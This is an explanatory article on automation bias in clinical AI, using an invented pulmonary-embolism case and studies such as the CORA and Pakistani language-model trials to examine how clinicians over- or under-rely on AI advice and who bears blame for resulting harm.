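# Automation bias and blame when clinicians follow AI advice they do not understand

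## AI advice in the clinic and the choice it puts to the clinician

Clinical AI is software that interprets medical data, such as a scan, a set of blood results or a doctor's typed question, and gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation. The clinician usually makes the final decision, which creates two problems. The first is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, links this bias especially to time pressure and heavy workload. The second is that it is unclear who should take the blame when a patient is harmed after a clinician acted on advice whose basis nobody at the bedside could inspect.

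### A scan at night

An invented case shows both problems. A patient arrives in an emergency department at three in the morning with chest pain, a fast pulse and shortness of breath. The doctor on duty suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung, and orders a chest CT scan with contrast dye. The hospital's AI system analyses the images and reports no pulmonary embolism, without giving a reason. The doctor, who is not a radiologist, also looks at the images and notices that one small branch seems darker than its neighbours. This could be a clot or blur from the patient's breathing. A senior radiologist will look at the scan at eight, and the doctor must decide whether to start a blood thinner before then.

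Untreated pulmonary embolism kills close to 30% of patients, according to *AI-Based Pulmonary Embolism Detection*, and prompt treatment with blood thinners lowers that to between 2% and 8%. The symptoms resemble those of many other heart and lung conditions, so the doctor cannot determine whether there is a clot by examining the patient again. But blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and a patient without a clot would face that risk with no benefit.

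Night is also a realistic setting. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* cites a 1,360% rise in on-call CT scans for embolism between 2006 and 2020. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team* describes a hospital network where, before the AI was installed, about seven in ten of the embolism patients transferred between hospitals had been diagnosed after hours.

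Software of this kind is generally accurate. *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (DePry, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) pooled six retrospective studies, with 9,102 scans, of two products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. On average, the software flagged 93% of the scans that showed a clot (its sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 98% of the scans that did not (its specificity). Sensitivity ranged from about 80% to 97% across the studies, five of which tested the same product.

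The doctor needs a different number, the chance that this patient has a clot although the software found none. It depends on how likely a clot was before the scan. Call that prior probability $p$. Then

$$P(\text{clot} \mid \text{clear result}) = \frac{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,p}{(1-\text{sensitivity})\,p + \text{specificity}\,(1-p)}$$

With the pooled figures and a prior of 15%, the answer is about 1.2%, or one patient in 80. With a prior of 50% it is nearly 7%, or one in 15. So the better the doctor's reasons for suspecting a clot, the less a clear result settles. (The sum assumes that the software misses clots at the same rate in every kind of patient, which is doubtful for small clots and blurred scans.)

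The same formula explains why a high accuracy figure for negative results can be weak evidence that the software is good at finding disease. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, reports that a negative result is right more than 99.9% of the time when the software looks for unsuspected clots on the routine scans of cancer patients. The figure is high largely because such clots are rare. If one scan in a hundred contains a clot, software that misses a third of them will still be right about more than 99.6% of the scans it marks as clear. At the hospital in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, an AI tool did miss about a third of unsuspected clots, finding 65.6% of those on the scans it analysed. It also left 21.3% of eligible scans unanalysed, so the absence of an alert could mean that the patient had no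 clot, that the software had missed one, or that it had never processed the scan.

### Four outcomes and two ways to be blamed

The doctor can follow the clear result or reject it, and the result can be right or wrong.

| | The AI is right: no clot | The AI is wrong: there is a clot |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows the advice | Correct decision. The patient avoids a needless blood thinner, and the doctor looks for another cause. | Over-reliance. The clot goes untreated. |
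| The doctor rejects the advice | Under-reliance. The patient takes on a risk of bleeding, and perhaps more tests, for no benefit. | Correct decision. Treatment starts in time because the doctor caught the error. |

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that the clinician should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that the clinician should have accepted. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, call roughly the same errors misuse and disuse, and treat both as obstacles to using AI as a second opinion in diagnosis. Reducing over-reliance alone is not enough, because a doctor who ignored the software altogether would never over-rely on it but would miss every clot that the software detects and people don't.

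The doctor can aim for the two correct cells only with some way of telling right results from wrong ones. Suppose the doctor has none, and take 800 clear results of which 10 are wrong, the one-in-80 rate from above. Following all of them leaves 10 clots untreated. Rejecting 80 at random catches one clot on average, leaves nine untreated, and puts 79 people on a blood thinner they do not need. Unless one missed clot is worse than 79 needless treatments, a doctor who cannot tell right results from wrong ones does best to follow them all. But then the doctor's review adds no safety, because every patient would get the same treatment without it.

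Real doctors have evidence of their own. The one in this case has a patient with a racing pulse and a dark spot on a scan, but no way to combine this evidence with the AI's result. The display looks the same whether the software detected the spot and correctly classed it as blur or missed it altogether. If the software detected it, the doctor's worry is already answered, but if the software missed it, the worry is new evidence and should count heavily.

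Others judge the doctor's decision later, when they know whether the patient had a clot. If the doctor withheld treatment and the clot was real, the record shows that the doctor suspected an embolism, saw something odd and still deferred to a program. If the doctor treated and the patient bled, the record shows that the doctor overrode a clear result on a hunch. Shefali Patil, a management scholar at the University of Texas, describes this bind in Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*: doctors who go against the AI and err have to explain why they ignored it, and doctors who go along with an AI error bear the responsibility because the machine is not a human being. Patil's co-author Christopher Myers, in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), calls the resulting burden "almost superhuman". Their article presents an argument about incentives and does not measure how often doctors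 receive either kind of blame. The argument requires only that observers judge after the outcome is known and that the doctor had to choose before then.

### Three kinds of clinical AI

The system in the case is an image reader, a program that looks for signs of disease in scans, X-rays or endoscope video. Image readers can be used at several points in the work. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that reorders a radiologist's queue, so that urgent scans come up first, from software that helps to interpret the image. Queue software acts before any human judgement, so the radiologist opens a scan already knowing that the software moved it to the top. Interpretation software can show its result while the radiologist is reading, or act as a second reader and show it only after the radiologist has reached a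 view.

A hospital can use the same AI tool at different stages of reading a scan, depending on the time of day. In the hospital that *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes, radiologists on the day and late shifts saw the AI's result on head scans as they wrote their reports. After midnight, a trainee wrote a first report without it, and a senior radiologist brought in the AI result the next morning. So only the night reader committed to a judgement before the advice came in. In the invented case, the doctor sees the AI's result at about the same moment as the scan and has no earlier reading to compare it with.

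Risk scores and alerts work from the patient's record instead of an image. The program uses measurements such as pulse, temperature and blood results to estimate the chance that something is about to go wrong, and it sends an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target. These systems run in the background and mostly act before the clinician has made a judgement, prompting someone to think about a patient who was not on their mind. Staff on a busy ward may also take the lack of an alert as reassurance, perhaps wrongly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a sepsis model in hospital use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. This means that, given a random patient who develops sepsis and a random patient who does not, the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared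 with 50% by chance. Staff had not noticed the weakness in routine use, which is understandable because a clinician sees one patient at a time and poor ranking shows up only over many.

The third kind is the language model that answers questions. The clinician starts the exchange, and can do so before forming a view, while forming it, or afterwards to check it. The doctor in the case might ask how far a clear scan rules out embolism when the suspicion of one is strong. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of OpenEvidence, a popular service of this type. The study followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their questions concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned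 diagnosis.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 35% to 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. People tend to ask about what they do not know, which is also where they are least able to notice a wrong answer. Three of the study's authors work for the company, and the study covers only use, with no data on whether the answers were correct or whether patients did better.

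### How many physicians use AI

The most widely quoted adoption figure comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The underlying report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% more carefully as "any awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question in January and February 2026, 72% named at least one use of AI in their own practice. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The remaining 19% reported no use.

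Much of this use is office work. In the survey, 28% of US physicians said they use AI for billing codes and visit notes, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 19% for drafting replies to patients' messages and 18% for translation. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17%, up from 12%, said they use AI to assist with diagnosis, the sort of decision in the night-shift case. The figures are self-reported, and nobody checked them against what hospitals had installed.

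### Opacity, oversight and the parties

An AI system is opaque when its user cannot find out why it gave a particular output. One cause is that companies keep the workings of their products secret, as Patil points out. The other is that image readers are usually neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled scans and store what they have learned as many numerical settings. Disclosing these settings would be of limited help, because the reason for passing the dark branch is not written in any of them.

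Doctors already depend on plenty of equipment they could not explain, but Sánchez distinguishes AI systems from other equipment by what they provide. A laboratory analyser provides a measurement for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system provides the interpretation itself, which used to be the clinician's job. Myers reports a common complaint from doctors that such output is sometimes right and sometimes wrong "and I don't know when or why". A doctor who knew when the software fails could handle the case quite well without knowing why it fails.

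A negative result is harder to check than a positive one. The software examined in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) reports whether an embolism is present, maps the clots it finds and scores how much clot there is. When it flags a clot, the doctor can check the marked spot for the usual causes of false alarms, which are lymph nodes and blur from movement, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* When the result is negative, no spot is marked, so the doctor has to reread the whole scan to check it. Added explanations may not solve this, because most of them make a system look more interpretable than it is, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

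The usual answer to these worries is human oversight, meaning that a person can check, reject or stop what an AI system proposes. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports the American Medical Association's (AMA) policy that AI in patient care should operate under physician oversight, and *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a later AMA framework that insists on keeping doctors central to care. The doctor in the case has all of these powers and could override the result with a single order, but must still judge whether to do so, and physicians get little preparation for that judgment. In the AMA survey, 73% of physicians had received some training in AI, but only 11% of those had received a lot.

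If the patient dies of a missed clot, there are four candidates for blame. The clinician made the decision and was the only one who had met the patient. The AI system produced the wrong result. The developer built the system, chose the scans it learned from, and set the point at which a suspicious shadow counts as a clot. The deployer, here the hospital, bought the system and put it into use.

The deployer's part is easy to overlook because the hospital made its decisions before the patient arrived. It chose to run the software at night with no senior radiologist on duty, and it decided what training to give the staff. Such choices affect whether accurate software does any good. DePry and colleagues describe a hospital that installed software to detect embolisms without changing its procedures or training its staff, and patients got blood thinners no sooner than before. The night-shift doctor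 probably had no say in the hospital's decisions. Patil notes that physicians do not control which systems their hospital buys, although 85% of those in the AMA survey said they want to be consulted about adopting AI or to be responsible for it.

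## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied whether cockpit computers installed to reduce human error led to new errors. They used "automation bias" to mean a mental shortcut in which a person follows the computer's cue instead of looking for information and weighing it.

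*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked at a simulated flight display. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and how to respond to them. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

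On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

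The idea reached medicine through studies of decision-support software. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and defined the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. They noted that most studies found better performance with the software, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses almost the same definition and adds that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

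These later definitions are easier to apply than the original because they don't require knowing what the user was thinking. But "over-rely" is unclear without a standard for how much reliance is right. The definition given at the start bases that standard on the reliability of the advice and the other evidence.

### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who went to an automated dispensing cabinet (a computerised drug cupboard) to get a patient's Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, but followed the screen. The patient received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, and staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood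 pressure and a slow heartbeat.

An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose a ward uses a sepsis alert, and a patient's blood pressure drifts down all evening without the risk score reaching the alert's threshold. The nurse would have called a doctor at nine if the ward had no alert, but instead waits for the alert, which never comes. If nobody would have spotted the decline without the alert either, the ward has missed a case of sepsis but has not made an omission error. Skitka could distinguish the two only because a second group of students faced the same events without an automated aid.

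The embolism scan from the night shift fits both definitions. If there is a clot and the doctor trusts the negative result, the doctor has acted on a wrong statement and also missed something the software did not mark. Anyone counting the two errors separately has to decide how to classify such cases. They may be common, since *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when the automated advice is that a case is normal.

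### Complacency, anchoring and defensive deference

Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe it as wrongly assuming that the system is running smoothly, and so not preparing for trouble. A complacent doctor might never check whether the software had processed the scan. Automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives the system's advice when making a decision. The two are hard to separate, especially in omission errors, where a person relies on the system by not looking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

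Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or opinion on later judgments, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer. Because anchoring depends on order, it would favour the doctor's own reading of a scan if the doctor made that reading before seeing the AI's result. Automation bias could still lead the doctor to drop that reading.

Defensive deference is knowingly following AI advice one doubts because rejecting it seems legally riskier. A doctor who does this may have weighed the evidence well and would decide differently if nobody were keeping records. People with automation bias, however, usually don't know they have gone wrong. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 trial in which the AI's misleading effect contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with its help, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. The two behaviors would look the same in a patient's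 chart, but better training might reduce automation bias and would not reduce the legal fear.

### When the more accurate system is wrong

Justified trust is hard to separate from automation bias. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, testing has shown that a piece of software is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree about 26 times. The software will be right in 18 of those disagreements and the doctor in eight. If she can't tell which of them is right in a given case, she should follow the software every time, because she will then be wrong in eight of the disagreements instead of the 18 she would get wrong by keeping her own answers.

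One of the eight gave up her right answer for the software's wrong one, and the patient was harmed. Whether this was automation bias depends on which part of He, Buijsman and Gadiraju's (2023) definition of appropriate reliance is applied. They ask users to rely on a system where it is "more accurate than humans", which she did. They also ask users not to rely on it when it is inaccurate, "or, ideally, whenever it is wrong". She did not meet that ideal, because she relied on the software when it was wrong.

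Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors have no pattern that a person could recognise, so the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. When errors are systematic, a person who can recognise the pattern should judge case by case. If the software's mistake was random, the doctor gave its advice appropriate weight and was unlucky. She gave the advice too much weight if the software often fails on blurred scans, she knew that, and she could see the blur.

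A patient's outcome does not establish whether the clinician showed automation bias. If a clinician notices that the software has analysed the wrong patient's scan and accepts the result anyway, she shows automation bias even if her own patient turns out to be healthy.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. These are commission errors, but we can't tell from the figures alone how many of the tracings the clinicians would have misread unaided. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was a mistake given the information available at the time, but doctors seldom have such a gauge.

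### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that bring in the missing comparison. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. The researchers count only the cases in which one party was right at first and the other was wrong:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

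$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

The measures leave out cases where the AI's advice matches what the person already thought, because researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. Researchers also need the person's answer from before they saw the advice. Without it, they can't distinguish a doctor who abandoned the right diagnosis because of the AI's advice from one who would have got it wrong alone.

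Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who follows it at random 70% of the time scores about 70% and 30%. All three pairs add up to 100%, so a total above 100% means the person has some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Reporting both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance shows whether a design change improves judgment or just makes people more compliant. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed roughly the same (72% without highlighting, 69% with it). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, people who saw explanations based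 on examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The AI could persuade them more easily whether its advice was right or wrong.

The measures are still fairly new. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found limited work on whether such measures generalize across fields. The measures also count every case of over-reliance as an error, including the eight unlucky cases in the example above, so a low relative self-reliance score is not enough to diagnose bias.

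### The CORA study

In August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues applied both measures to doctors (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). They built CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and gives an answer with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They answered each question alone first, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their original choice.

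Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are enough to work out where the gain came from:

| | Physician first wrong | Physician first right |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 171 decisions, of which 110 ended right | 473 decisions, of which 467 ended right |
| CORA wrong | 44 decisions, of which none ended right | 48 decisions, of which 31 ended right |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 110/171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians did not defer blindly, since blind deference would have pushed relative self-reliance towards zero. The two figures add up to about 129%, so the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

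CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who always copied its answer would on average have done better than the physicians who used their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone, and these physicians did not outperform CORA alone. Under-reliance was their more frequent error, mainly because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. They rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times.

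How much of the gain CORA caused is less certain, because no group of physicians simply reconsidered their answers without it. Some changes had nothing to do with following advice. In six decisions, a physician who was right, and whose answer CORA shared, switched to a wrong one. On the other hand, none of the 44 decisions in which both were wrong ended right, which suggests that second thoughts alone did not fix many mistakes. (Those questions may also have been harder, and CORA's wrong answer may have held some physicians back.)

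### What the average hides

The results look quite different once the decisions are split by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

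When a passage seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians gave up their first answer in 77% of the cases where the advice was right and 65% of the cases where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. When no passage seemed to support the advice, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice, but also two-thirds of the right advice.

A passage that seemed to support CORA's answer was real but weak evidence that the answer was right. In the disagreements counted here, CORA was right 84% of the time when a passage seemed supportive and 67% of the time when none did. The physicians gave way to CORA in about 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, a much larger difference. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. When the answer is wrong, a physician who checks such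 a passage, as the citation was meant to encourage, becomes more confident in it.

The researchers observed perceived support rather than randomly assigning it, so the table cannot prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians who were unsure of an answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Some wrong answers may also have been more tempting than others, with or without a citation. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic, and with no passage.

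The groups are also small. The 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its true size could be quite different. The physicians also had to rate every passage before continuing, whereas a doctor on a busy ward might see that an answer has citations and never open them.

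### Why people give automated advice too much weight

The oldest explanation of automation bias is that people stop checking the computer because checking takes effort and the computer is usually right. Skitka tested this against another explanation, that people do check but discount what they find. She asked 70 students to imagine a plane in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and told them how reliable each source was. With both readings in front of them, the students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. People also showed no overall preference for the computer in two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, although they leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something.

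This suggests that the students at the flight display followed bad instructions because they had not looked at the gauges. It does not explain the error of the nurse at the drug cabinet, who had both pieces of information, noticed the conflict and still believed the screen. It is also unclear where the saved effort went, since students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than students without it and said they had worked just as hard. In another experiment, with 144 students, telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference to their errors. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced only the commission errors.

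Divided attention is a closely related explanation. A person with several tasks moves attention away from the one that rarely goes wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Janhonen and colleagues call part of the process "learned carelessness", and argue that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs. Divided attention explains omission errors well, because nothing prompts the person to look, but it is a poor explanation for the CORA results. Those physicians had one question at a time, with the evidence on the screen and an instruction to assess it.

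Another proposal is that people defer to the computer as an authority. An inflated belief in the aid's accuracy does not explain why Skitka's students followed its mistakes, because they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it notified them of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation does not show that the feeling caused the errors. Citations may also make advice seem more authoritative. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. In the CORA study itself, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the prestige of a particular source cannot explain why physicians deferred to the advice.

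Fluent language is the newest and least tested of the proposed causes of automation bias. Sánchez considers it plausible that smooth, assured prose makes the bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Research on explanations provides some indirect evidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people believed long, plausible-sounding explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without a written explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations slightly improved decisions overall, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

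*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used an AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. Explanations may build trust, or people who already trust the system may use them more. None of these studies isolates fluency, which would require giving people the same advice in polished and in clumsy wording. Fluency also cannot explain the CORA results, because the model only picked an option on the multiple-choice questions, and the text that the physicians found convincing came from the guidelines and textbooks.

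## What happened in experiments when the AI was wrong

Researchers who study how clinicians respond to bad AI advice usually write the wrong advice themselves and mix it with correct advice, so they know which suggestions a clinician should have rejected. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

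Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose correctly for 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* quotes Dratsch as saying that the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers in particular, but that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising.

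The 60-point gap among the inexperienced readers is larger than the harm from the wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit that correct suggestions presumably had. If these readers would have got 60% right with no suggestion, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. If they would have got only 40% right, correct suggestions added about 40 points and wrong ones took away about 20. The published comparison doesn't show which is the case. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier than the rest, and the ten correct suggestions at the start may have taught readers to trust the system.

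### A trial with 44 trained physicians

The most informative test with a language model is a randomised trial from Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) and later published in NEJM AI. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, so they should have been well protected from bad advice if training helps.

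Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the model's recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and planted clinically significant errors in three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

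Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

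The 14-point difference between these averages probably understates the effect of the errors. The averages cover all six cases, and three of those had no planted error in either group. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three must have been about 28 points. The effect was probably larger still among physicians who opened the recommendation, since those who never opened it could not have been misled by it. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 in the other group, as one would expect if some cases went normally and others went very badly.

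The trial was small, with six cases and physicians from one country. The model's age matters less than it might seem, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but the trial measured what physicians do when the advice they are given contains a mistake.

A more serious limit is that both groups had access to AI, so the trial shows that faulty advice is worse than error-free advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without AI. Its 58 physicians were also in Pakistan and also trained to use language models. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues scored well above that second figure,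 at 73.3%, even with half the recommendations sabotaged, but the two trials' scores are not directly comparable. Physicians with unaltered AI advice scored 13 points lower in the companion trial, so its cases may have been harder or its participants weaker.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, raised a different objection to the trial, that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter can mislead a doctor, and so can a confident remark from a senior colleague. The trial found that physicians gave weight to wrong advice, but it did not show that they gave it more weight because a machine produced it, or more than a usually reliable source deserves.

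Settling this would take a control group that receives the same recommendations, word for word, from a source described as an experienced colleague with the same record of accuracy. The effect specific to automation would then be

$$(\text{score with right AI advice} - \text{score with wrong AI advice}) - (\text{score with right colleague's advice} - \text{score with wrong colleague's advice})$$

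If this came out near zero, the objection would be correct. Adding a group that received no advice would also answer the earlier question of whether physicians given wrong advice do worse than physicians given none.

An older experiment, reported in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), came close to this design. Dermatologists judged from a photograph whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy, saw advice, and judged again. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from their peers. The two groups responded to the advice about equally, which matched an earlier finding with radiologists and chest X-rays. Laypeople who judged art in the same project made more use of advice labelled as AI. The dermatologists' result favours the objection, but not decisively. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 37 dermatologists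 and an AI accuracy of 83%, so each group was small and saw little wrong advice.

The objection that a colleague could have misled the doctors just as easily is a good point about what caused the errors. It matters less to a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes, because a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation has failed to catch it either way. A faulty program can also give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

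### Mistakes that real software made

Planted errors may not resemble the errors AI systems make. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by using a working system and its real errors. They asked 28 pathology experts, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images without the AI and, at least two weeks later, assessed the same 20 with its estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

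On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without time pressure, their estimates missed the true value by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With a ten-second countdown, the error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

The experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average with the AI, but some right answers became wrong. Rosbach and colleagues classified estimates as right or wrong using a 25% threshold, which decides whether a sample is fit for sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with it. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

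The countdown made such losses worse but not more frequent, with 19 occurring under the countdown and 19 without it. The wrong estimates missed by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight during the countdown.

Some of the 38 losses may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating cells by eye is imprecise, and an expert who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any advice. To measure this variation, the researchers would have needed a group that did the second round unaided.

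Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, collected both answers in a single session, which makes that kind of drift less likely. The 94 participants were radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, and radiography students. Each received up to three examinations of an arm, wrist or hand from a pool of 21. They judged the plain images first, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, and finally its verdict with a confidence percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

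| | Accuracy before any AI feedback | Accuracy after the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |

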